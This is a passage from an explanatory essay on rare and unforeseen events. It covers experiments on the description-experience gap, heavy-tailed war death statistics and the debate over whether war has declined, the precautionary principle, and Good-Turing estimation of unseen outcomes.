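| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

In the first row, the rare event is a 20% chance of getting nothing. Most students who read about that chance took the sure 3, while nearly all of those who drew samples took the gamble. In the third row, 72% of the students who drew samples accepted a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The difference between the two groups, called the description-experience gap, averaged 36 percentage points and was always in the direction expected if the students who drew samples gave the rare event less weight.

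The students who drew samples stopped after a median of 15 draws, about seven per gamble. Averaged over the six choices, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. This affected which gamble they chose. When the rare event was a prize, 23% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble that included it, compared with 58% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected. When the rare event was the bad outcome, the figures were 92% and 50%.

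The skewed binomial can't account for all of the 78%, although Hertwig and colleagues describe the figure as consistent with it. In the first and fourth choices, where the rare event was a 20% chance of zero, 49 of 50 students saw it less often than expected. For an event that likely, no number of draws gives a person more than an 80% chance of doing so, and even at 80% the probability of getting 49 or more out of 50 is about one in 5,000. In the other four choices the share was 68%, much closer to the 59% that seven draws per gamble would produce. So either the result in the first and fourth choices was a fluke or something other than skew affected the sampling.

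In the last choice, about two thirds of the students who drew samples saw only zeros from the gamble with the prize of 32. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, seven zeros are still compatible with a prize that comes up a third of the time. But people tend to expect even a small sample to closely resemble its source. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who later developed prospect theory, called this belief the "law of small numbers", a joke on the law of large numbers, under which frequencies reliably settle near the true probabilities only in large samples. A person who holds this belief sees no reason to correct for having made only seven draws.

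Small samples also make choices seem easier than they are. Wulff and colleagues calculated that the average payoffs people saw while sampling differed by about 40%, but the true expected values in the described problems differed by 19%. Someone who sees a clear winner after a few draws may well feel ready to stop sampling.

### Seventy thousand choices

A study with 25 people per cell can easily exaggerate an effect. Wulff and colleagues collected the raw data from 80 data sets, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. People who had drawn samples chose as if they underweighted the rarest outcome more often than people who had read the odds. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, about a quarter of what Hertwig and colleagues had found, and it went in the expected direction in 21 of 33 comparisons.

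The gap varied greatly by type of problem. When people chose between a gamble and a safe option, it was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, it almost disappeared. But two studies supplied 56% of the choices between two gambles, and the measure is crude for such choices because both options can have an unlikely prize, as with a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. A measure that takes both prizes into account still showed a gap for these choices, though a smaller one. Many real decisions about disasters resemble the choice between a gamble and a safe option, since people can pay a known cost for protection or take their chances.

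The samples were again small, with a median of 20 draws across both options. When people chose for themselves when to stop, they failed to see at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of cases.

If sampling error were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear once people see the rare event as often as its probability implies. Experimenters have tried to arrange this by requiring 100 draws, or by describing to one group exactly what another group had seen. In the studies that Wulff and colleagues compare, an average gap of 14.8 points remained, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Most choices in experiments that controlled the sampling included a safe option, so the 14.8 points should be compared with 20 points, not 9.7. Wulff and colleagues also picked out 3,681 choices in which people had happened to see nearly the right frequencies. A gap remained in five of the six problems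 with enough data to check.

They nevertheless conclude that small samples are the largest single cause. That may be right, but a fall from about 20 points to 15 doesn't show it, especially since some of the methods reduced the sampling error without removing it.

### Overweighting what they saw, underweighting what was there

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested the possible causes one at a time. At the University of Nottingham, 198 people valued gambles based on decks of cards in two colours. One group read the percentages. A second turned over all 40 cards in each deck, knew that this was the whole deck, and had an on-screen record of the cards. A third did the same without the record, to test the effect of memory. A fourth had the record but wasn't told that it had seen the whole deck, to test whether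 people dislike not knowing the odds. The fifth had the same conditions as the fourth but saw only 18 cards, so the frequencies it saw were always slightly wrong.

The overall gap was 9.35 points, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. When Cubitt and colleagues changed one factor at a time, only sampling bias had a significant effect, in cases where the 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour. This is good evidence that sampling bias matters, but weaker evidence that the other factors don't, because each group had only about 40 people. The gap between reading the odds and seeing the whole deck without a record was slightly larger than 9.7 points and was still not significant.

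Cubitt and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's valuations to estimate decision weights. A decision weight measures how likely a person treats an outcome as being, after allowing for how much they value extra money. For a prize with a true probability of 2.5%, the median weight was 9.6% among people who had read the odds and 4.1% among those who had seen the whole deck with a record, both above the true probability. Among people whose 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour, the weight was 1.2%. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that people generally overweight rare events even when they learn about them by sampling, and that sampling bias hides this overweighting. There are exceptions, such as a 10% chance that got a weight of only 6.5% without the record.

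People who learn from experience can underweight a rare event relative to its true probability while overweighting it relative to how often they saw it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10% and a person sees it once in 20 draws. If she acts as if its probability were 7%, she gives it more weight than the 5% she saw but less than the true 10%. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, separate these two comparisons. They call the difference between the weight people give an event and the frequency they saw distortion, and they attribute the shortfall of that frequency from the true probability to sampling error. The comparison with the true probability is what matters to anyone worried about a real hazard.

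Researchers still disagree about how experience distorts the weight people give to outcomes. Cubitt and colleagues found less overweighting after experience than after description, while two earlier analyses that Tiede and colleagues discuss found more. In their own experiments, Tiede and colleagues found clear differences in distortion between people who read about both options and people who sampled both. These differences disappeared when people read about one option and sampled the other, so sampling a gamble does not by itself determine how people weigh its outcomes. *The Experience-Experience Gap* compares two ways of learning by experience. People preferred options with rare large prizes in one task, but this preference vanished or reversed in the other, where they learned less about the full range of outcomes. This exploratory analysis suggests that people's preferences depend on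 how completely they learn the distribution of outcomes.

The Nottingham experiment is limited as evidence about black swans because the participants always knew the payoffs, so even those who never saw the rare colour knew that it existed. The students in Haifa who saw only zeros had no idea there was a prize of 32.

### Small samples from memory

People can underweight rare events even after long experience. *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) reviews experiments in which people chose 100 times and saw after every choice what both options had paid. Rare events still had too little influence on their choices. In all the leading models from a competition to predict choices from experience, a person recalls about five past outcomes of each option and picks the option that did better in them. If people do roughly this, a long record helps them only a little,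 because they use just a small sample of it.

Recency, the tendency to give late observations more weight than early ones, would have a similar effect. A simple model of it updates an estimate V after each new outcome x:

new V = old V + a(x − old V)

If a is 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one 20 draws back about 0.2%. The estimate fluctuates as much as a plain average of nine observations, however long the record is. About 82% of the time, the last 20 draws contain no instance of a 1% event, and any earlier instance has almost no weight in the estimate.

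Hertwig and colleagues found signs of recency in Haifa, where the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%. Later studies had mixed results. Wulff and colleagues found that recency appeared when people decided for themselves when to stop and disappeared when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This suggests that part of the effect may not come from memory. If people stop as soon as one option looks better, their last few draws will tend to favor the option they choose, even if they weigh every draw equally.

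*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a "wavy" pattern in human choices after a rare event, rather than a simple increase in caution. For a few rounds, people act as if the event has become less likely, with a low point about three rounds after it. Their sensitivity then rises, peaks after 12 to 15 rounds, and fades again.

A 2025 dispute concerns a simpler rule, in which people count how often each option beats the other and choose the one that wins more often. This rule tends to favour an option that usually pays slightly more but occasionally loses heavily. The original proposal added that when neither option wins more often, people lean towards rare large gains. Vanunu and Newell (2025), in *The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions*, object that other experiments show a robust preference for options whose rare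 outcomes are bad, even after controlling for which option wins more often.

### When people read about the rare event

A description has the opposite effect because it tells everyone about the rare outcome, which seven draws from a gamble with a 2.5% chance of a prize would usually miss. According to prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between described risks, people give small probabilities too much weight. This would explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* puts worldwide spending on lottery tickets at about $250 billion a year, even though most people know that a jackpot is very unlikely. The paper also mentions marketing research in which a few very bad reviews disproportionately hurt a product that most customers liked.

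These experiments described events using only plain numbers, so people can overweight a described event even without vivid detail. A vivid account probably makes the error worse, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily recall an example. A detailed story of one plane crash gives them an example but leaves out the flights that landed.

Doctors and parents can therefore disagree about a vaccine while relying on the same facts. Hertwig and colleagues use the example of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Official information at the time put the risk of seizures at about one in 14,000 children. A parent who reads this has to imagine a child having a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen one. If the official figure is right, the parent is likely to give the risk too much weight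 and the doctor too little.

Giving people a description of the risk as well as their own experience doesn't reliably correct the error. Hertwig and Erev report that the gap persisted when people had both, and Tiede and colleagues cite several studies in which such people relied mainly on experience. A warning about a rare hazard will therefore probably influence people less as uneventful years go by, even if they still remember the stated risk. Hertwig and Erev suggest that something similar may have happened before the 2008 financial crisis. Bankers and homeowners could have read that housing booms sometimes end in a crash, but few had recently experienced one.

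## Losses in which one event outweighs all the others

In the experiments on choice, the rare loss had a fixed size, such as 32 points. Wars and pandemics vary in size, and a few of the worst account for a large share of all the deaths. People who have seen too few of them can therefore misjudge the average death toll even more than they misjudge how often these events happen.

The tallest man on record was 2.72 metres tall, and if he joined 100 people of average height, the group's average would rise by about a centimetre. Deaths in war vary far more than height. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) compiled a list of 565 wars and other mass killings between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, their later paper on the same data, gives a median of 40,000 deaths and a mean of about 1.07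 million. The mean is 27 times the median because of a few enormous conflicts. The Second World War, at about 73 million deaths, accounts for 12% of the total.

### How a power law works

Many heavy-tailed quantities roughly follow a power law, also known as a Pareto distribution. Above some minimum m, the probability that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x multiplies the probability of a loss above x by the same factor, 2^(−α), however large x is. If α is 1.1, about 47% of the losses above 10 also exceed 20, and about 47% of those above 10,000 also exceed 20,000. In contrast, about half of all men are taller than 1.75 metres, but none is taller than 3.5 metres.

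Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. One American would then be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone running past everybody in random order would see long stretches of very short people and, rarely, someone tall enough to shift the average height of everyone passed so far.

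The largest losses matter so much because their size can nearly make up for their rarity. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, they can be sorted into bands that each start at twice the size of the one before. With α = 1.1, each band contains 47% as many losses as the band below. Those losses are twice as large on average, so the band adds 93% as much to the total. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and the mean is infinite. When α is above 1, the mean is αm/(α − 1), where m is the smallest possible loss.

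If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a minimum of 1, the true mean is 1.1/0.1 = 11. The largest losses, making up a fraction q of all cases, account for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the total, which is q^(1/11) here. For q = 0.001 that share is 53%, so more than half of the mean comes from the largest one in a thousand losses, those above about 534.

Suppose an analyst has a sample of 100 losses. The probability that it includes none of these very large ones is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Samples with no such loss have a mean of about 5.1, less than half the true mean. The other 10% of samples have a mean of about 67, roughly six times the true mean. An analyst whose sample has no very large loss cannot tell from the sample that most of the expected loss is missing.

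More data helps, but very slowly. For any sample size n, about nine in ten samples include none of the largest 1/(10n) of cases. The table gives the average of the samples that include none.

| Sample size | Average without the largest cases | True mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.5 | 11 |

Taleb points out that the law of large numbers still holds here but works too slowly to be useful. For heights, the typical error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With α = 1.1, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 billion times as much.

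Cirillo and Taleb add that we should expect the measured average of violence to be lower than the true one. This holds for most samples, but the average over all samples equals the true average, which is exactly 11 in the example. The towns' flood records are skewed in the same way, but humanity has only one history of wars, so we can't pool it with others.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest observation

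Since the sample mean is so unreliable, statisticians can instead use extreme value theory to estimate the shape of the tail and calculate the mean from that. Engineers use the same theory to predict floods higher than any on record, and AI researchers have begun to apply it to language models.

The usual procedure is to choose a high threshold and study only the amounts by which losses exceed it. A theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that, for a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow one formula if the threshold is high enough:

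P(excess > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ when ξ is positive, and losses have an upper limit when ξ is negative. The analyst estimates σ and ξ from the losses above the threshold, and the formula gives probabilities for losses of any size, including sizes that have never occurred.

Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, which left 331 conflicts, and estimated ξ at about 1.5 and σ at about 90,600. With these values, 3.3% of such conflicts would kill more than 10 million people, and 0.7% would kill more than 100 million, which no war has yet done. But about one conflict in 2,400 would kill more than 7.2 billion people, the world's population in 2015. An α of 1/1.5, or 0.67, also makes the mean number of deaths infinite, which is impossible because the population is finite.

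Their solution is to stretch the scale. If H is the world's population and L the threshold, they replace each death toll y by

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

When y is 10 million deaths, z is almost the same as y. When y is 3.6 billion deaths, half of humanity, z is about 5 billion. As y approaches H, the world's population, z grows without limit, so the formula can be fitted to z. Converting the result back to deaths gives a finite mean, which is called the shadow mean because it includes wars larger than any in the data.

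For this calculation they scaled each death toll to the 2015 population and used a threshold of 145,000. The observed average above the threshold was 17.7 million deaths, and the shadow mean was about twice as high, at 36.9 million.

The factor of two is much less certain than the claim that the observed average is too low. The 2015 paper's introduction puts the shadow mean at 1.5 times the observed one or more, and Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts it at three times or more. Cirillo and Taleb's formula, with the parameters they publish, gives only about 30 million, or 1.7 times the observed average. About 60% of that comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share of humanity than the worst on their list, the war of the Three Kingdoms in China, which killed about 19% of the people then alive. Most of the shadow mean therefore depends on the assumption that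 the same curve continues beyond the data.

They tested how much the shape of the tail depends on bad records, since estimates for China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century range from 8 to 36 million deaths. Choosing different death tolls between the lowest and highest estimates hardly changed ξ, which describes the tail's shape. When they drew 100,000 new samples from their data, ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5% of them.

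But the mean can remain almost unknown even when the exponent is well estimated. In the example with α = 1.1, 100 cases give an estimate of α with a standard error of about 0.11. The mean is 5.8 if α is one standard error higher, at 1.21, and infinite if α is one standard error lower, at 0.99.

The theorem also doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer cases to fit it to. Cirillo and Taleb note that many supposed power laws are really lognormal, a distribution that can look much the same over the observed range but has fewer extreme cases further out. The extrapolation also assumes that future losses come from the same process as past ones.

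### The dispute over whether war has declined

In 1858 the English historian Henry Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining in Europe. Both world wars occurred within the next hundred years. Cirillo and Taleb think the psychologist Steven Pinker repeated Buckle's mistake in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that many kinds of violence have declined.

Pinker's claim about major war is narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. Since 1945, wars between great powers and between developed states have fallen almost to zero, a pattern the historian John Gaddis named the long peace. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker insists that this pattern describes the past and that his book repeatedly denies that major wars have become impossible.

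Cirillo and Taleb respond that the peace is too short to mean much. On their list, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps differed from that average by 114 years on average. If such wars start at random at a constant rate, any given 60-year period has about a 52% chance, e^(−60/93), of passing without one. They also found no trend since 1500 in how often large conflicts began.

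A forum post, *No peace in our time?*, objects that the average gap between very deadly wars, calculated over 2,000 years, doesn't account for population growth. If violence per person stays the same, a larger population should have such wars more often, so the average is too long for the present. The objection is fair, but correcting for population growth still doesn't establish a decline. With death tolls scaled to the modern population, the average gap is 35 years, and 60 years without such a war still has a probability of about 18%.

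Researchers also disagree about whether to scale war deaths by population. Pinker does, which makes ancient wars look larger. Clauset objects that this assumes wars grow in proportion to the number of people in the world, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. The results also depend on what counts as a single war. Pinker treats the Mongol invasions as one event, but they lasted more than a century, and historians divide them into anywhere from 12 to 55 conflicts.

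In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb used simulations to test the fall in death tolls from conflicts since 1945. Each simulated history began with the Second World War and continued with about 206 conflicts drawn at random from a fixed distribution. He fitted a straight line to each history. The real death tolls fell by about 156,000 per conflict. The simulated slopes had a standard deviation of 404,000, so the real fall could easily be chance.

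However, this test could hardly have come out any other way. If all 206 later conflicts had killed nobody, the slope would have been only about −32,000 per conflict, because one high point at the start barely tilts a line through so many others. The test couldn't have distinguished even that outcome from chance, so its result is not evidence that violence has stayed the same.

### How long the peace would have to last

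In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked how long the peace since the Second World War would have to last before it counted as a change. He used the Correlates of War data, which list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and the battle deaths in each. The data exclude civilian deaths and civil wars. The largest war is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. Clauset classed the top quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large.

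| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset's model assumes that nothing has changed since 1823. It keeps the year in which each war began and draws each war's size at random from the 95 recorded sizes. In 62% of the resulting histories, there was a peace like the real one, with no more than five large wars in at least 64 years. About 11% had a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

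The 62% counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in the record, which is appropriate if people noticed the peace first and then chose 1945 as the dividing line. If the years from 1940 to 2003 were instead fixed in advance, the expected number of new wars would be about 33, including about eight large ones, and the probability of five or fewer large wars would be roughly 15%. Neither probability is low enough to rule out chance.

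To find when the peace would become convincing, Clauset extended the simulations into the future, with a new war every 1.91 years on average. He compared them with a world in which large wars continued to occur only every 12.8 years. After about another 100 years, 95% of the simulations had more large wars than that world. In other versions of the model, this took up to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

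The long wait reflects how little information rare events provide. Five large wars in 64 years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 over such a period. The rate before 1940 would have produced about ten, so large wars could have become 80% rarer or slightly more common. An 80% drop would surely be dramatic, yet Clauset concludes that if the underlying process did change, "it cannot have been a dramatic shift". A University of Oslo blog post more accurately says that he has not yet rejected the hypothesis of no change.

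If the model is right, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in any century. Clauset also calculated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. He told Nautilus that nobody should use this as a prediction, and that the absence of such a war suggests the rules of conflict changed sometime before 1823. The simpler explanation is that the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800. Cirillo and Taleb's upper limit is meant to keep a model from allowing more deaths than there are people.

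Later work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller supports the pessimists on how wars escalate. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he found no change in the probability that a small war becomes a very large one. He estimated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that one in the next 100 years will cause battle deaths exceeding 1% of the world's population, or at least 70 million people.

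None of these tests uses much of what people know about the wars. They use dates and deaths, and don't distinguish a war between France and Germany from one between any other two states. Pinker relies on other evidence, such as shorter military service, lower military spending relative to income and the near disappearance of territorial conquest. He adds that many observers noticed the change more than three decades before he wrote, so it isn't just a pattern someone found afterwards in a lucky run. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakens the point about conquest, but a sceptic still has to explain the other evidence. Clauset accepts that a model including who fought and why might need less than a century to detect a change.

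The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Pinker says that wars may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive, and that in that case asking whether the world is safer overall is meaningless. Cirillo and Taleb reply that the mean includes the worst wars, so anyone uncertain about those cannot claim that violence has fallen. They are right if violence means the expected number of deaths. But a government deciding whether to fortify its border with a particular neighbour needs the probability of one kind of war, and it can learn something about that without knowing the mean.

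### Extremes with causes of their own

A power law suggests that great disasters begin in the same way as minor ones. *Prediction* (2010) describes a great earthquake on this view as a small one that "did not stop growing", so nothing distinguishes it in advance. The physicist Didier Sornette disagrees. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he argues that some extremes are larger than even a power law would predict, because a separate mechanism produces them. He calls them dragon-kings because a dragon is a different kind of animal from the rest and a king's wealth lies far above the distribution of his subjects' wealth.

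Sornette's examples include stock market crashes, epileptic seizures and the sizes of cities. Feedback drives crashes. Suppose a market falls by 10% on one day in 1,000. If days were independent, the probability of three such days in a row would be one in a billion. But if falling prices force investors to sell what they bought with borrowed money, the first fall makes the second much more likely. Sornette therefore measures the whole run of losses rather than single days. He thinks that such systems often approach a tipping point before the extreme event, and that researchers can detect the approach.

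If Sornette is right, extrapolating from ordinary losses underestimates the risk of the very largest ones, but there may be some warning of them. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), a later essay by Sornette, claims that his group issued successful warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before major falls in Chinese shares. These successes don't show how well the method works, because that also depends on how many warnings were false alarms and how many crashes had no warning. An event can also have a distinct cause and still be unpredictable. Sornette counts earthquakes among the events with distinct causes, and nobody can yet reliably predict when a great one will strike.

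Feedback is still a good reason to look for causes as well as fit curves. A bank regulator can measure how much investors have borrowed even if the data contain no crash. This can show that the risk of a crash is higher than usual, but not when the next one will happen.

### Precaution when the loss could be total

When the worst losses make up most of the expected loss and the data can't establish how likely they are, a cost-benefit analysis has no reliable estimate of expected loss. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a different rule for such cases. Under this rule, people should not take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to take it.

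Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets all her money, with a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Each round has an expected gain of 8.9%, so by the usual calculation she should always accept. But the probability that she has any money left after 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Her expected wealth grows only because the average includes the rare cases in which she wins every round and becomes extremely rich. A society that keeps accepting small risks of total failure is in a similar position, and after extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

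The argument is strong when the loss is total and people repeat a risk that doesn't fall from round to round. If the gambler's risk halved every round, starting at 1%, her chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. Taleb and colleagues confine their rule to specific domains so that it doesn't forbid everything, since most bad outcomes, including most wars and financial crashes, leave survivors who can recover.

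Pinker objects that planning for the worst case has dangers of its own. Money spent on preventing one improbable catastrophe can't go towards preventing others. He blames such thinking for wasteful American military spending and for the Iraq War, which its supporters defended with the image of a mushroom cloud. A forecaster can also keep saying that the catastrophe is still to come, however often the prediction fails.

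These examples don't quite refute the narrower rule. A nuclear attack by Iraq would have been terrible but not the end of the world, and starting a war is itself an action that someone would have to prove safe. The rule is harder to apply when refusing to act could also lead to ruin. A new vaccine technology might carry a small risk of worldwide harm and might also be the only way to stop a far worse pandemic. Demanding near-certainty that the vaccine is safe gives the risk of the pandemic no weight. To decide whether to use the vaccine, people would have to estimate both probabilities, however poor the data.

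## Outcomes of a kind never seen before

A war with a billion deaths has never happened, but analysts can describe it and argue about its probability. They can't do that for an outcome they haven't thought of. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) distinguishes the surprise of seeing something one had judged impossible from that of seeing something one had never imagined. The paper illustrates the difference with a traveller in an unfamiliar region who expects to see crows and comes across a giant panda, having never considered that there might be pandas there.

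### Unknown odds and unlisted outcomes

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. Knight drew the distinction to explain profit, which he saw as the reward for bearing uncertainty.

The Ellsberg paradox shows that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, as if black had a probability below one third. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if black has a probability above one third, so no single probability for black fits both choices.

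But these people do know which colours are in the urn. If a blue ball came out, they would not have even vague odds for it.

### Why a zero stays at zero

Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis H, after evidence E, the probability

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

If the prior probability P(H) is zero, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability of zero whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

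Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose a person gives it one chance in a million, and astronauts then return with samples that are a billion times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour. If the person had instead given the hypothesis a probability of zero, no samples could have raised it.

Cromwell's rule helps only with hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Suppose an investigator believes that either pilot error or engine failure caused a crash, and gives each a probability of 50%. Pilot error would produce the observed pattern of wreckage one time in a million, and engine failure one time in 10,000, so Bayes' rule gives engine failure about 99%. The real cause could easily be metal fatigue, which might produce that pattern half the time, but the investigator left it out, so the listed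 causes share all the probability. The low overall probability of the wreckage under the two listed causes, about one in 20,000, is a warning sign. Bayes' rule divides by this number, so someone who looks only at the final 99% will miss it.

The investigator could add "something else" to the list and give it 5%. That is sensible, but the 5% is hard to update because it is hard to say how likely any particular wreckage would be under "something else". When there is a long record of similar cases, the investigator can use it to estimate how much probability to reserve.

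### Counting the kinds seen once

Statisticians call the total probability of all kinds not yet observed the missing mass. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it during the Second World War, while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, explain that operators picked part of each key from a book of three-letter sequences and tended to reuse some entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had already appeared. His wartime assistant, I. J. Good, published the method with his permission in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953).

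If n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in N observations, the Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ n₁/N.

Suppose a safety agency has 100 accident reports, each with one cause, and 12 of them name a cause that appears in no other report. If we compare each report with the other 99, its cause is missing from them 12% of the time. The next report to arrive is in almost the same position relative to the 100 already on file, so about 12% of future accidents should have a cause that isn't in the file. Hsu (2025) derives the formula this way in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*.

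Simple frequencies would give unseen causes a probability of 0%. Good gives them 12%, and because all the probabilities must add up to 100%, he also lowers the estimates for rare causes that the agency has seen. If five causes appear twice, a cause seen once gets a probability of 0.83 in 100 (2 × 5/12 ≈ 0.83) instead of 1 in 100.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, because each left-out report is compared with 99 others instead of 100. McAllester and Schapire show that this bias is at most 1/N, which is one percentage point for 100 reports. Chance causes larger errors. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error in the worst case at about 0.61/N, which for 100 reports means a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Guarantees that hold for every distribution are even weaker. McAllester and Schapire's 95% upper limit adds 92 points to the 12%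 estimate, so it exceeds 100% and excludes nothing. With 10,000 reports, it would add about 9 points.

### What the 12% leaves out

The Good–Turing estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen causes. It doesn't identify them, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) stresses that such results don't apply to individual unseen events. The estimate also doesn't measure harm. Accidents with new causes will account for 12% of the losses if they are on average as costly as the others, but 93% if they are 100 times as costly.

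Even the number of unseen kinds may be unknowable. Shakespeare's works run to about 885,000 words. They contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 occur only once, so the missing mass is only about 1.6%. Yet Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more words, and said that no upper bound is possible. He could have known any number of words that he used too rarely to turn up in his works.

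It is easier to predict how many new kinds the next batch of data will contain. Good and Toulmin, in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, give a formula for this. If the new data are t times as large as the old, the expected number of new kinds is

t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …,

where n₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. Say the accident file has 12 causes seen once, five seen twice and two seen three times, and ignore the common causes, whose terms cancel out on average. For another 100 reports, the formula gives 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new causes. For another 400, it gives 48 − 80 + 128 = 96. But if only one cause had appeared three times, that 96 would be 32. Good and Toulmin warn that the estimate becomes useless once the enlarged sample is more than about twice the original, although a mathematical adjustment can sometimes stretch this to five times.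 Within these limits such forecasts are useful. Geneticists use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

The estimate also depends on how people classify the cases. If the agency classifies accidents only as human, mechanical or weather-related, each cause will appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If it records every detail, no two accidents will match and the estimate will be 100%. So the 12% applies only under one classification. A broad category such as "human error" can also hide a new kind of accident, much as the naturalist's count sheet could hide a black swan.

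The reports also need to be independent and to come from stable conditions. If one faulty batch of parts causes six accidents, the file will contain fewer one-off causes than if the six accidents were unrelated. If engineers fix every cause after its first accident, all later accidents will have new causes. The estimate will then correctly be 100%, even if accidents are becoming much rarer, because the missing mass is a share of accidents and doesn't measure how often they happen.

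### When nothing has appeared only once

Good warned that his results are less reliable when n₁, the number of kinds of outcome seen exactly once, is small. The estimate is worst when n₁ is zero, which is common in safe industries.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give a simple example that can be illustrated with two industries, each with 100 recorded accidents and one usual cause. Other causes account for one accident in 10,000 in the first industry and one in a million in the second. In both industries, all 100 accidents will almost certainly have the usual cause. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero for both, and no other method could tell them apart from these records, even though the missing mass differs by a factor of 100. The rule of three still limits the combined share of all other causes to about 3% of accidents, but that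 limit is not very reassuring if one of those causes would be catastrophic.

Mossel and Ohannessian also prove that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every distribution, however much data it has. The same is true of the probability that the next loss will exceed the largest so far. But the proof guarantees only that any given method will, for some distribution, have more than a 0.01% chance of being wrong by more than 0.01%, though they didn't try to improve these numbers. The example of the two industries is more worrying in practice.

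Heavy tails make it easier to estimate how much is still unseen. If the frequencies of the kinds roughly follow a power law, there are always many rare kinds, and those that appear once indicate how many are still missing. The Good–Turing estimate then becomes accurate as the data grow. It fails when each kind is, say, half as common as the one before, because too few kinds then appear once.

### Zabell on probabilities for new kinds

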